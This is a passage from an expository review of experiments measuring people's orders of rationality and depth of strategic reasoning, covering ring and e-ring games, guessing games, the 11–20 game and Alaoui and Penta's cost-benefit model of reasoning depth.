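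The exclusion restriction barely changes the distribution of subjects across orders of rationality, but it changes how we can interpret the counts. If we drop both the restriction and the tolerance for errors and assign each subject the highest order that her eight choices allow, the counts from order 0 to order 4 are 6, 31, 33, 25 and 21, close to Kneeland's 7, 27, 31, 25 and 26. Without the restriction, however, the 33 subjects assigned order 2 are at most 2-rational and could all be only 1-rational.

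Of the 89 subjects whose highest possible order was 1, 2 or 3, 58 repeated their actions in every later position, as the restriction predicts. Twenty of the other 31 missed an IU strategy in one position but played the IU strategy in both games in a later position. Some of them probably made a mistake in the easier position, in which case Kneeland's count is too low for them.

Among the 58 people who fitted order 1, 2 or 3 exactly, 51 made the choices that a level-k model with a random level 0 predicts. The weaker assumption didn't change how these 51 were classified, but it means their classification doesn't depend on a guess about level 0.

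Kneeland found a higher share of sophisticated subjects than earlier work had. Jin compares the 44 percent of Kneeland's subjects at order 3 or above with the share that two older studies of matrix games classified as equilibrium players, a category that includes level 3 and higher. Stahl and Wilson found 21 percent in 1995, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found 16 percent in one treatment and 4 percent in another in 2001. The ring itself may encourage longer reasoning because it makes the chain of dependence so plain, a concern that motivated the e-ring games of Cerigioni and colleagues.

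*Bounded rationality in games*, Kneeland's doctoral dissertation, describes an earlier form of the study that also estimated whether subjects' beliefs were consistent with one another. No subject satisfied all three of the conditions that together suffice for Nash equilibrium (rationality, belief in others' rationality and consistent beliefs). Kneeland concluded that inconsistent beliefs were a more likely reason for the failure of equilibrium than a lack of rationality.

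### Half-trusting players and rules of thumb

The restriction sorts people into those who are certain that the next player is rational and those who ignore that player's payoffs. Many people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose Player 2 believes that Player 1 is rational with probability *p* and otherwise chooses at random. In Game 1, he chooses action a regardless of *p*. In Game 2, his expected payoff is 14 − 6*p* from a and 12 + 6*p* from b, so he switches to b when *p* is above one sixth. A Player 2 who thinks Player 1 is four times as likely to choose at random as to be rational therefore makes the switch that is supposed to identify him as order 2.

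The problem gets worse further along the ring. With the payoffs in the table, Player 3 needs to give Player 2's IU strategy a weight of only one sixth, and Player 4 needs even less. A subject who gives each of the others a 20 percent chance of playing the IU strategy, and otherwise expects a random choice, will choose the IU strategy in all eight decisions. She is only 1-rational, because she doesn't believe that the others are rational, yet she would be classified as order 4.

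Partial trust in other players' rationality can raise a subject's measured order above the true one, but never lower it. The 78 percent of subjects whom Kneeland placed below order 4 are therefore still evidence against RCBR, apart from those who chose by mistake. Reading the measure more loosely, so that order 2 means thinking Player 1's rationality is likely enough to act on, works less well as a reply. The probability needed depends on the payoffs, so the same person could have a different order in a ring with different payoffs.

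Rules of thumb cause a different problem. Suppose Player 2 thinks that people avoid extremes and will take the row with the middling payoffs. He then expects b in Game 1 and a in Game 2, and his best responses are c and a. He is reacting to the payoffs of someone he considers irrational, which violates the restriction. If he chooses the same action in both games as Player 3, and does so again as Player 4, he is still correctly placed in order 1, with one choice counted as an error. If his other choices are affected too, he may fit no pattern and be placed in order 0, although he is rational. Kneeland's sample can't have included many rational subjects misclassified this way, since only one subject chose the dominant action in both games but fitted no pattern.

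An experimenter can also do without the restriction, as Friedenberg and Kneeland did. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2024) classify subjects only by how many rounds of deletion their choices survive, and they report that Lim and Xiong took the same approach to a variant of the ring games in 2016. This avoids any assumption about what irrational players do, or what others expect them to do, but it again gives only upper bounds on how many steps subjects reason about rationality.

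### What happens when the payoffs change

Jin suspected that two features of Kneeland's payoffs had helped her subjects. In Game 1, the IU strategies were also the rows with the highest totals. And for Players 2, 3 and 4, one of the wrong actions had the lowest total and included a payoff of zero, which made it easy to avoid. Students at Berkeley played two new pairs of games, 96 students to each pair. The IU strategy never had the highest total in either pair. The first pair had no zeros, while in one game of the second pair the IU strategies of Players 2, 3 and 4 had the lowest totals and included zeros.

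None of these changes affects the order in which a theorist deletes actions. The table gives the percentage of subjects who chose the IU strategy in each position. Kneeland's figures are for her 80 main subjects.

| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeland, Game 1 | 95 | 91 | 90 | 83 |
| Kneeland, Game 2 | 99 | 79 | 48 | 41 |
| Jin, first pair, Game 1 | 99 | 85 | 63 | 42 |
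| Jin, first pair, Game 2 | 98 | 84 | 59 | 56 |
| Jin, second pair, Game 1 | 99 | 45 | 17 | 11 |
| Jin, second pair, Game 2 | 99 | 79 | 35 | 44 |

The first pair reproduced Kneeland's distribution of orders, with more than 40 percent of subjects at order 3 or above. So the favorable totals in her Game 1 had not inflated her results much, presumably because a subject also had to get Game 2 right. In the second pair, the share at order 3 or above fell to 10 percent. The drop starts with the choices subjects made as Player 2. In the game with unattractive IU strategies, 99 percent of subjects chose the dominant action as Player 1, but as Player 2 only 45 percent trusted Player 1 enough to choose a row that could pay them nothing if Player 1 was irrational.

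The exclusion restriction also did worse in Jin's data. In positions beyond their measured order, subjects repeated their action more than 80 percent of the time in Kneeland's data but less than 60 percent in both of Jin's pairs. Many of Jin's subjects chose the dominant action twice but fitted no pattern even with one error allowed (17 percent in the first pair and 35 percent in the second). Haste may explain part of this, since Jin's subjects played 24 games with at most 60 seconds for each, while Kneeland's played eight with at least 90 seconds for each. Jin concluded that the measured distribution is reliable as long as the IU strategies aren't the ones with low totals and zeros.

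In *Essays on Strategic Sophistication*, Zhao (2021) tested whether individuals keep the same order of rationality when the payoffs change. Two hundred subjects at the University of California San Diego played Kneeland's two games and two modified ones in every position, for a total of 16 games. They alternated between original and modified games and got no feedback. The modified games kept the dominant action's payoffs but gave Players 2, 3 and 4 a focal action, one that stands out. This action had the highest average payoff and no zero payoffs, but it was not the IU strategy.

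| Percentage of subjects at each order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeland | 6 | 23 | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| Zhao, original games | 7 | 24.5 | 37 | 13 | 18.5 |
| Zhao, modified games | 29 | 55 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Zhao's distribution in the original games is statistically indistinguishable from Kneeland's. In the modified games, 95 percent of subjects chose the dominant action as Player 1, the same as in the original games. But the share playing the IU strategy in both games fell from 68 to 16.5 percent for Player 2, from 32 to 7.5 percent for Player 3 and from 27.5 to 1.5 percent for Player 4. As Player 4, 80 percent of subjects chose the focal action in both modified games.

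Thirty-seven of Zhao's subjects had order 4 in the original games. In the modified games, 8 of them had order 3, 6 had order 2, 10 had order 1, and 13 made choices that fitted no order. Random mistakes can't explain the change. If subjects err on about 5 percent of choices, roughly 25 of the 37 should have made all eight modified choices correctly, and none did. Anyone who assigned probability 1 to the others' being rational, and to their believing the same of each other, would have had no reason to be distracted by the focal actions. These subjects seem to have trusted the others' rationality enough to act on it with Kneeland's payoffs but not with Zhao's. Player 2's most common pair of choices, the IU strategy in one modified game and the focal action in the other, also suggests partial trust, since it fits neither order 1 nor order 2.

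Across all subjects, the correlation between a person's order in the original games and in the modified games was only 0.11. Predicting a person's order in the modified games from their order in the original ones was correct for 27.5 percent of people, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing at random among the five orders.

Zhao had anticipated that the focal actions might matter and had preregistered an alternative classification. It resembles a level-k model in which the first level plays the focal action and each higher level best-responds to the level below. With this classification for the modified games, the correlation with the original orders rose to 0.35 and the predictions were right for 41 percent of people, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four levels. The improvement also depended on Zhao's switch to a statistical method that gives everyone a best-fitting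 level, however poor the fit. Under Kneeland's rule, which allows at most one error, the focal classification left 39.5 percent of subjects unclassified and the correlation was 0.06.

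## Whether the measured order changes with the game

Zhao's subjects played only ring games, and changing the payoffs was enough to change their measured orders. Other experimenters have had each subject play quite different kinds of game. If an order measured in one kind predicts choices in another, the tests measure something about the person rather than a response to one set of payoff tables.

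### Undercutting games and guessing games

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten two-player games from two families, without feedback. They assigned levels using a level-k model with a random level 0 and a separate type for equilibrium play, so they measured levels rather than orders of rationality.

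The first family consists of four undercutting games, which they invented. In one of them, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 if the other's number is above 4, and otherwise by picking exactly one less than the other's number. A level-1 player expects a random number and picks 4. A level-2 player expects 4 and picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and players at all higher levels pick 1, which is also the only equilibrium choice.

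The second family consists of six guessing games that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford used in 2006. Each player has her own range and her own target, and she earns more the closer her guess is to her target times the other player's guess. Suppose she can guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and he can guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. At level 1 she expects him to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 420. At level 2 she expects him to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of her range, so she guesses 273. In equilibrium she guesses 210 and he guesses 300.

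| | Two undercutting games | Two guessing games | One family against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with the same level in both | 57.6% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Same, if levels were random draws | 26.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |
| Pairs that swapped rank for each pair that kept it | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.10 |

The ratio in the bottom row shows whether, in pairs of subjects, the one with the higher level in one game also had the higher level in the other. It is near 1 if levels in the two games are unrelated and near 0 if the subjects' ranking stays the same. For the last column, Georganas and colleagues estimated one level per subject for each family of games, using all the games in that family.

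A subject's level in the undercutting games did not help predict her level in the guessing games. Within the guessing games, prediction beat chance by a statistically significant margin, but by less than four percentage points. Only 6 percent of subjects had the same level in all six guessing games, while 39 percent had the same level in all four undercutting games. The 39 percent is weaker evidence of a stable level than it appears, because a given level picks the same number in three of the four undercutting games. A subject who simply repeated her choice of 3 in those games would be classified as level 2 each time.

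The instability in the guessing games could come from a poor measure. Only 14 percent of the guesses matched any level's prediction exactly, and a statistical model of errors assigned levels to the rest. That model tends to label haphazard guesses as level 1, because a level-1 player is unsure what the other will do and so loses little by straying from her best guess. Georganas and colleagues therefore reanalysed the 2006 data, from subjects who had to pass a test on calculating best responses to take part. Those subjects had the same level in two games 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent expected by chance. Their levels also became steadier when several games went into each estimate, as one would expect if noise were hiding a real trait, but the Ohio State subjects' levels did not.

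Georganas and colleagues conclude that people have several rules of thumb for choosing in games and that features of the game determine which one they use. On this view, a payoff table or a lesson in best responses prompts people to reason in levels, and a formula with ranges and targets often doesn't. One of their results fits this well. When they changed a guessing game's payoffs to create dominant strategies, overall behaviour hardly changed and very few subjects chose a dominant strategy, though no belief about the other player can explain passing one over.

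Direct measures of ability didn't predict levels well either. Every subject first took five short tests: an IQ test, a memory test, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, a bidding problem, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions invite a quick wrong answer. Of the ten comparisons between a test and a family of games, two showed significant differences between levels. Subjects at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games did worse on the eye-reading test, and subjects at level 2 in the guessing games did best on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The second result makes sense if sharper people are good at earning money, because most opponents behaved like level 1, which made level 2 the most profitable. A player who thinks further than her opponents can earn less than one who judges them correctly, so a higher level doesn't always mean better strategic thinking.

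Subjects also chose actions against the participants with the highest and lowest total quiz scores. In the undercutting games their levels were higher against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer, so at least some of them could reason through more steps than they normally did. In the guessing games the opponent made no difference to their levels.

### A game designed for measuring

Some of the instability might come from games that measure order poorly. Cerigioni and colleagues propose two requirements for a good game. First, a game that tests for a given order should also test for every lower order, through a separate choice at each step. A two-player table can't do this for four orders, because it has only two roles. Second, the payoffs should not lay out the chain of reasoning for the player. Ring games meet the first requirement but fail the second, because players can follow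 the chain of payoffs directly to the dominant action.

Cerigioni and colleagues' answer is the e-ring game, which has two players, a sender and a receiver. Each gets one or two messages, and the receiver gets either the same number as the sender or one more. A player's payoffs depend on how many messages she has, which creates four roles. The table gives their example, with the roles numbered so that Role 1 has the dominant action. Each cell lists an action's payoffs when the other player chooses a, b and c, in that order.

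| Action | Role 1: sender, two messages | Role 2: receiver, two messages | Role 3: sender, one message | Role 4: receiver, one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 60, 80, 40 | 20, 40, 80 | 80, 60, 80 | 80, 40, 60 |
| **b** | 80, 20, 20 | 180, 160, 120 | 200, 120, 140 | 160, 140, 100 |
| **c** | 160, 120, 180 | 100, 140, 200 | 120, 100, 180 | 180, 80, 140 |

Action c is dominant for Role 1. A player in Role 2 doesn't know whether the sender has one message or two, and gives each a probability of one half. If she believes the sender is rational, she expects c from Role 1 and rules out a for Role 3, because b always pays Role 3 more than a. Action c is then worth at least 170 to her and b at most 140. A player in Role 3 faces Role 2 or Role 4 with equal probability. If she is 3-rational, she expects c from Role 2 and rules out a for Role 4. Her average payoff from c is 140 if Role 4 chooses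 b and 180 if Role 4 chooses c, while b gives her 130 or 140. A player in Role 4 knows that she faces Role 3. If she is 4-rational, she expects Role 3 to choose c, in which case c pays her 140 and b pays 100.

Every order from 1 to 4 has its own role, so the game meets the first requirement. It meets the second because Roles 2 and 3 each depend on two other roles. Someone in Role 3 who follows the payoffs may move on to Role 2 or go back to Role 4, and the layout does not show which of the two leads to the solution.

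Cerigioni and colleagues had the same 229 engineering students at Universidad Carlos III in Madrid play all the main kinds of game. Each student made eight choices in ring games and eight in e-ring games, played a pair of two-player games with four actions each, and entered guessing contests like Nagel's with fractions of two thirds and one third. The order measured for a student in each kind of game is an upper bound, as in Friedenberg and Kneeland's experiment.

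Some students got much higher orders in the games with fewer choices. Of the 52 students who got at most order 1 in both the ring and the e-ring games, 85 percent got order 2 or more in the two-thirds contest, 63 percent in the four-action games and 38 percent in the one-third contest. Many students who named numbers low enough to count as order 3 or higher in the two-thirds contest gave reasons like birthdays and lucky numbers. The ring games also seemed to help students reach higher orders. Among 48 students who got at most order 1 in at least two of the three other tests, 21 percent reached order 4 in the ring games and 8 percent in the e-ring games. Students who had played the ring games first had average orders about 10 percent higher in the e-ring games.

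This evidence for the two requirements depends on treating the order measured in one game as correct and a higher order measured in another game as an error. That only makes sense if each student has one true order. Results in the 2019 version of the paper by Cerigioni and colleagues give little support to that idea. None of the 229 students had the same order in every game, and only 14 percent stayed within two neighbouring orders. The correlation between orders in the ring and e-ring games was 0.24, and the correlations between the ring games and each of the other tests were between 0.09 and 0.13. Only the two guessing contests, which are nearly the same game, correlated strongly, at 0.67. Only 29 percent of pairs of students included one whose order was at least as high as the other's in every game.

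Part of this scatter follows from the method. A test with one choice gives a looser upper bound than a test with eight, so a student with a fixed true order would get different numbers from the two tests. A low correlation between the ring and e-ring games is harder to explain this way, since both involve eight choices among four actions. The e-ring games had the strongest correlation with university entrance scores, at 0.24, against 0.12 for the ring games. This suggests they are a somewhat better test, though entrance scores account for only about 6 percent of the variation in e-ring orders.

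### Opponents that reason fully

Neither experiment controlled what subjects believed about their opponents. A student may reason perfectly well in every game but expect other students to handle payoff tables better than multiplication. Her measured order would then change from game to game even though her ability stayed the same. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the opponents with computers whose reasoning they described to the subjects.

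According to the instructions, the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that every participant tries to do the same, and believe that every participant believes the computers try to earn as much as possible. These rules make the computers 3-rational, so a subject who accepts them can reach order 4. In a comparison condition, each subject faced choices that other subjects had already made against the computers. Neither condition left room for concern about the opponent's earnings, so the main difference was what subjects could assume about the opponent.

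The 293 subjects at National Taiwan University played two ring games in all four positions, then three two-player guessing games. In the guessing games, each player picked a whole number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer it was to two thirds, one third or one half of the other's number. About half the subjects played against the computers first, and the rest against the human choices first.

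Subjects reasoned further against the computers. More than 97 percent chose the dominant action as Player 1 in both conditions, so they understood the tables equally well. In the other three positions, the share playing the IU strategy in both ring games was 10 to 15 percentage points higher against computers. In the guessing games, the share who picked 1, the IU strategy, rose by 13 to 16 points, and the share at order 4 rose from 16 to 30 percent. Among subjects who did not pick 1, the distributions of guesses in the two conditions were statistically indistinguishable. Playing against computers seems to have led some subjects all the way to the solution without much changing the others' guesses.

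Against computers, 38.2 percent of subjects had the same order in the ring games and the guessing games, and 41.3 percent did against human choices. Chen and colleagues compared each figure with the average from simulations in which the two orders were unrelated, which was 32.8 percent for computers (p = 0.058) and 40.3 percent for human choices (p = 0.77). They conclude that orders are more stable when beliefs are controlled, but one p-value just above 0.05 and one far above it don't establish that the two conditions differ.

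The table shows how many subjects had each combination of orders against the computers.

| Order in ring games | Guessing: 0 | Guessing: 1 | Guessing: 2 | Guessing: 3 | Guessing: 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27 | 54 | 15 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 39 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 52 |

These counts strengthen the case for stability in one way and weaken it in another. The 32.8 percent benchmark comes from drawing both orders from a single distribution of each subject's lower order. Drawing each order from the distribution for its own kind of game gives 26.5 percent, so the excess over chance is nearly 12 points. Using a single distribution may also have hidden some stability in the choices against humans.

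But almost all of the excess comes from the bottom row, the subjects at order 4 in the ring games. Of these 74 subjects, 52 were also at order 4 in the guessing games, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Among the other 219 subjects, 60 had the same order in both, slightly fewer than the 66 or so expected by chance. No subject was at order 3 in both. Most subjects at order 2 in the ring games were at order 1 in the guessing games, and so were most subjects at order 1 in the ring games. So the experiment separates people who can solve both kinds of game from people who can't, but it gives little reason to think that orders 1, 2 and 3 are lasting differences between people.

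Subjects' rankings held up better than their exact orders. In the table above, about 0.3 pairs of subjects swapped places for each pair that kept its ranking. That is close to the ratio within the undercutting games and far below the 1.10 that Georganas and colleagues found between their two families of games. The subjects at order 4 account for much of this result too. Chen and colleagues also found that rankings were preserved more often than reversed when subjects played against human choices, though less clearly. When their subjects played against computers, each additional correct answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test went with an order about 0.3 higher in the ring games and 0.6 higher in the guessing games, while memory made no difference.

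### Unstable reasoning or changing beliefs

The computers' effect on choices is good evidence that beliefs account for some of the low orders that experimenters measure. The Ohio State subjects who played higher levels against the top scorer are further evidence. But beliefs don't seem to be the whole explanation, because orders below 4 remained unstable even when everyone had the same reason to expect a rational opponent. About 70 percent of the subjects in Taiwan had an overall order below 3 even against the computers. Some of them may not have believed the instructions or known how to use them. Many seem to have played safe, since 38 percent of subjects chose the action with the best worst-case payoff in both ring games when they were Player 4 against the computers.

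The instructions may also partly explain the higher orders against computers. The three rules describe a chain of beliefs about beliefs, which could prompt subjects to consider for the first time what an opponent expects of them. Cerigioni and colleagues tried to remove this kind of prompting from their games. The greater stability against computers appeared whichever condition came first, but subjects always read the rules before they faced the computers. Comparing the two orders of play therefore can't show whether subjects' beliefs changed or the rules taught them how to reason.

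Ability may also depend on the game. A ring game requires reading four tables carefully, while a guessing game requires repeated multiplication, and a person can be better at one than the other. The cost-benefit model of Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, in which a player stops reasoning when another step is no longer worth the effort, also suggests that people will reason to different depths in different games. Under either explanation, the ranking of people could be fairly stable while their exact orders changed, which is roughly what happened against the computers.

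Epistemic game theory doesn't require a player's order of rationality to be the same in every game. The order depends on what she believes about particular opponents in a particular game, and she can consistently be certain that they will spot a dominant row but doubt that they will see why 1 is the right guess. The 22 percent of Kneeland's subjects classified as order 4 were therefore students playing that ring game against other students. Using that figure to predict play in an auction or a market requires assuming that beliefs about opponents, and the ability to act on them, carry over. The correlations across games give little support for that assumption.

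## Limited ability or low expectations of the opponent

A subject who plays the IU strategy as Player 2 in a ring game but not as Player 3 has stopped after two steps of reasoning. She may be unable to reason from Player 1's table through Player 2's table to her own. Or she may find this easy but doubt that Player 2 will consider Player 1's table, in which case another action may well be her best response to what she expects.

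A subject who can't reason any further makes the same eight choices as one who expects little of Player 2. Training would help only the subject who can't reason further, while learning that Player 2 is a mathematician would change the choices only of a subject who had underrated him.

A player's cognitive bound is the most steps of reasoning she can take in a given game, and her behavioural level is the number of steps her choice reflects. In a level-k model, her behavioural level is one more than the number of steps she expects her opponent to take, up to her cognitive bound. A player with a bound of 2 who thinks her opponent is brilliant plays at level 2, and so does a player with a bound of 10 who expects her opponent to take one step. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either a player's bound or her expectations, but not both, and observe her again.

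### Thinking until the next step costs too much

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014; final version 2016) models how the bound on a player's reasoning depends on the game. Reasoning starts from an anchor, the action *a*₀ that a player would choose without strategic thought. In a symmetric game, the first step leads to *a*₁, the best response to *a*₀; the second leads to *a*₂, the best response to *a*₁; and so on. Players in this model compute best responses without trouble, but have difficulty realising that the opponent may have thought as far as they have.

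The cost of the *k*-th step of reasoning, *c*(*k*), varies between players and represents their skill at the game. The value of that step, *v*(*k*), depends only on the game's payoffs. A player stops at her cognitive bound, the first *k* at which *c*(*k*) ≤ *v*(*k*) but *c*(*k* + 1) > *v*(*k* + 1).

Suppose that Ann's first four steps of reasoning cost 4, 7, 12 and 5, that later steps cost 2 each, and that every step is worth 10. She stops after two steps because the third would cost 12. She can't know that later steps cost less until she reaches them, so she compares only the next step's cost with its value. If each step were worth 12, she would take the third one, see the pattern and have no reason to stop after that. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people's understanding varies with payoffs as if they made this comparison, not that they make it consciously.

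Since cost depends on the game, the model makes no simple prediction about whether people will think further in chess for high stakes or in an easy game for low stakes. It does make predictions for games that share the same path *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, where the costs should be equal. *Information, Higher-Order Reasoning and Contingent Thinking* (Taneva, 2026) finds that the more players relied on private information in dominance-solvable games, the lower their orders of rationality were. Costs may explain this, but subjects could also have expected the others to find those games confusing, so the result could reflect either limited ability or low expectations of the opponent.

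To get from Ann's bound to her choice, the model adds her view of her opponent Bob's cost function. She works out where he would stop, as far as she can follow, and takes one step more. This leads to three predictions:

1. **Higher stakes for both players.** The value of every step rises or stays the same, and the costs don't change. The point where the next step costs too much can only move further along, both for Ann and for Bob as she sees him. Her behavioural level rises or stays the same.
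2. **A more sophisticated opponent.** Suppose Ann's bound is 4. If she thinks Bob stops after one step, she plays at level 2, and if she thinks he stops after two, she plays at level 3. Once she expects three steps from him she plays at level 4, and a still cleverer Bob makes no difference.
3. **Higher stakes for one player.** If Ann expects Bob to stop early, raising her stakes alone changes nothing, because she already has ability to spare. If she is playing at her bound, raising Bob's stakes alone changes nothing.

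Ann's choice also depends on how many steps of reasoning she thinks Bob expects from her. Suppose her bound is 5 and she thinks his is 3. She normally expects him to play at level 3, so she plays at level 4. But if she believes he expects her to stop after one step, she expects him to play at level 2 and plays at level 3.

### Naming a number from 11 to 20

Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions on a game they adapted from one by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, worth five euro cents each. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets *x* extra tokens. If they name the same number, each gets 10 extra.

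The natural anchor is 20, the best number for a player who ignores her opponent. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. A player's level is therefore 20 minus her number, except that 11 could come from level 9 or any higher level. In Arad and Rubinstein's original game, which has no bonus for a tie, the best response to 11 is 20. The best responses then form a cycle, and a choice of 19 could come from level 1 or level 11.

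The subjects were 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In half of the sessions, Alaoui and Penta recruited equal numbers from the humanities and from mathematics and the sciences, and told the students which group they belonged to. In the other sessions, everyone took a test of strategic reasoning, and the experimenters told the top half that their score was high and the bottom half that it was low. Below, "stronger group" means the science students and high scorers, and "weaker group" means the humanities students and low scorers. These names reflect how the groups seem to have seen each other.

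Each subject played against someone from her own group, against someone from the other group, and against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing within that group. The third case tests beliefs about beliefs, because whoever chose that number was facing a member of his own group and had no reason to think about hers. Subjects played each case twice with *x* = 20 and twice with *x* = 80. They had a new partner each time and learned no results until the end.

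The choices moved in the predicted directions:

- With *x* = 80 subjects chose lower numbers than with *x* = 20, in both groups and against every kind of opponent.
- Subjects in the stronger group chose lower numbers against each other than against the weaker group. Subjects in the weaker group also chose lower numbers against the stronger group than against each other.
- Subjects in the stronger group chose lower numbers against a weaker opponent who was facing them than against one who had been facing his own group. For the weaker group, the two conditions made essentially no difference.

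The last result fits the model because a player who has reached the limit of her ability against a strong opponent can't respond when his expectations become further refined.

As in the undercutting games, subjects who played at a higher level against a stronger opponent must have been able to do so against the weaker one, provided the opponent's label changed only their beliefs. Calling a student "low" may well lower her confidence, but her own label stayed the same throughout, so this can't explain why her choices changed with the opponent. A more serious worry is that a student may think harder when she faces a mathematician, whereas in the model her bound doesn't depend on whom she is playing. Extra effort would produce the same pattern as a change in beliefs.

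These comparisons also don't show whether subjects were limited by their own ability or by low expectations of their opponents. Raising *x* for both players changes each subject's incentive to think and her belief about her opponent's incentive at the same time.

### Teaching one player but not the other

Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, added two methods for separating these effects, which Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) also present. In the first, the tutorial method, 80 of the 120 subjects received a tutorial after the main games. It explained how the chain of best responses leads infinitely sophisticated players to 11, but not what people actually choose. They then played again with *x* = 20 against opponents who had not had the tutorial.

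Comparing a subject's choices before and after the tutorial, against the same kind of untutored opponent, shows whether a limit on her understanding constrained her earlier choice. If she chose 17 because she expected others to choose 18, she still expects that after the tutorial and should choose 17 again. If she chooses a lower number instead, the tutorial taught her something she could use, so her earlier choice reflected a limit on her understanding.

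| Average change in the number chosen after the tutorial | Against own group | Against the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | −0.71 | −0.32 |
| Weaker group | −0.85 | −1.92 |

The largest drop occurred in the weaker group facing the stronger one, where the model predicts the most subjects at their limit. Alaoui and Penta call the smallest drop insignificant in one passage and significant at the 5 percent level in another. The other three drops are significant at the 5 percent level or better.

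After the tutorial, the stronger group's numbers were on average 1.06 higher against the weaker group than against each other, and the weaker group's were 1.14 lower against the stronger group than against each other. Combined with the table, these figures imply that before the tutorial the gap was about 0.7 for the stronger group and less than 0.1 for the weaker one. The weaker group distinguished much more between opponents once they understood the game better, so limited understanding seems to have kept them from acting on what they already believed.

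Alaoui and Penta conclude that the bound was binding for "a large fraction" of subjects against opponents they considered more sophisticated. They compared distributions of choices, so they could not count these subjects, but the averages imply a minimum. A choice can fall by at most 9, from 20 to 11, so an average drop of 1.92 means that at least 21 percent of the weaker group's choices against the stronger group fell. The drops of 0.71 and 0.85 imply minimums of only 8 and 9 percent. The true shares are probably much higher, since few people would lower their choice by the full 9.

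The tutorial method assumes that the tutorial improves a subject's understanding and changes nothing else. It may not have improved everyone's understanding. When both players had received it, only 48 percent of the stronger group and 55 percent of the weaker group chose 11, so many subjects either didn't absorb the lesson or doubted that their opponents had. The tutorial can also change a subject's beliefs. Once she knows the solution, she may find it hard to imagine that others don't, or she may take the tutorial as a hint that the experimenters want low numbers.

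In a second experiment, Alaoui and Penta gave 60 new students the same kind of test, but used only those who scored in the middle half and told them nothing about their scores or their opponents'. This time the tutorial had no significant effect. If tutorials lowered numbers merely by hinting at 11, or if practice lowered them, the drop should have appeared here too. Alaoui and Penta infer that these subjects thought an unknown opponent was less sophisticated than themselves, and so could have reasoned further than they did.

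But the two experiments also differed in what a tutored subject could believe about her opponent's beliefs. In the second, she played against a number that an untutored student had chosen against another untutored student, so she knew that her opponent had not expected a tutored player. In the first, the instructions specified only that her opponent had not received the tutorial, so she could wonder whether he knew that she had.

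### Raising the stakes for one player

The second method, the replacement method, isolates the effect of a subject's own stakes. Raising *x* only for Ann would not isolate it, because Ann may expect Bob to react to her stronger reason to think. So Alaoui and Penta had Ann play with *x* = 80 against a number that Bob had chosen in a game where he and his opponent both had *x* = 20. In effect, a low-stakes player replaced Ann in Bob's game, so raising her stakes changed neither his situation nor his beliefs.

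In the first experiment, 40 subjects played under these rules. Subjects in the stronger group lowered their numbers against their own group by 0.74 on average when only their own stakes rose. Raising their opponents' stakes as well made no further difference. The weaker group did not respond significantly to either change. The instructions were complicated because subjects had to keep track of payoffs and labels for an opponent and for the opponent's opponent.

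The second experiment was simpler and had no labels. Subjects lowered their numbers when only their own stakes rose, though the result just missed significance (p = 0.054). When their opponents' stakes rose too, subjects lowered their numbers by a further 0.55 (p = 0.023). Their own payoffs were the same in both cases, so the further drop is good evidence that they considered how much reason their opponents had to think hard.

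These subjects' response to their own stakes is harder to interpret. According to the model, they should not have responded, because the tutorial had shown that their bounds were not binding. The model also implies that higher stakes cannot lower a number by more than the tutorial does, since the tutorial makes reasoning almost effortless. Yet in the stronger group, higher stakes lowered the number by 0.74 and the tutorial by 0.71, though the two drops came from different subjects.

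One possible reason is that higher stakes can change a best response directly. The predictions for this experiment assume that each subject is sure how far her opponent will reason. Suppose instead that Ann thinks Bob will choose 20 with a 46 percent chance and 18 with a 54 percent chance. With *x* = 20, her expected payoff is 28.2 from choosing 19 and 27.8 from choosing 17. With *x* = 80, it is 55.8 from 19 and 60.2 from 17. She therefore moves from 19 to 17 when her stakes rise, without reasoning any further or changing her mind about Bob. The tutorial comparison avoids this problem because *x* is 20 before and after.

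### Whether the numbers reflect steps

All of this treats a choice of 17 as the result of three steps of reasoning. Every number from 11 to 20 corresponds to some level, so no choice in this game could show that a subject was not reasoning in levels. Alaoui and Penta accept that the game is unsuitable for testing level-k models against rival theories. They assume that subjects reason in levels and chose the game to study how those levels change.

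The game can't test orders of rationality either. When *x* = 20, each number from 11 to 19 is a best response to some number, and 20 is a best response to a belief that puts 70 percent probability on 11 and 30 percent on 13. Every number survives every round of deletion, so all are consistent with RCBR. A subject who moves from 18 to 16 after a tutorial has become more sophisticated only if her chain of best responses starts at 20.

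Response times provide some evidence that people reason in steps. When economists timed subjects in Nagel's guessing game and in several versions of the 11–20 game, higher-level choices took longer, as expected if each step takes time. Larger rewards led to higher-level choices, as Alaoui and Penta had found, but also to shorter response times. If each step took the same time whatever the reward, response times would have risen. The result makes sense if people take a step faster when they have more to gain from it, just as they choose faster between two options when one is clearly better.

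In another version of the game, the usual method assigned implausibly high levels of reasoning to many subjects, and their response times did not suggest that they had thought that hard. So the same kind of choice can come from careful reasoning in one version and from something simpler in another.

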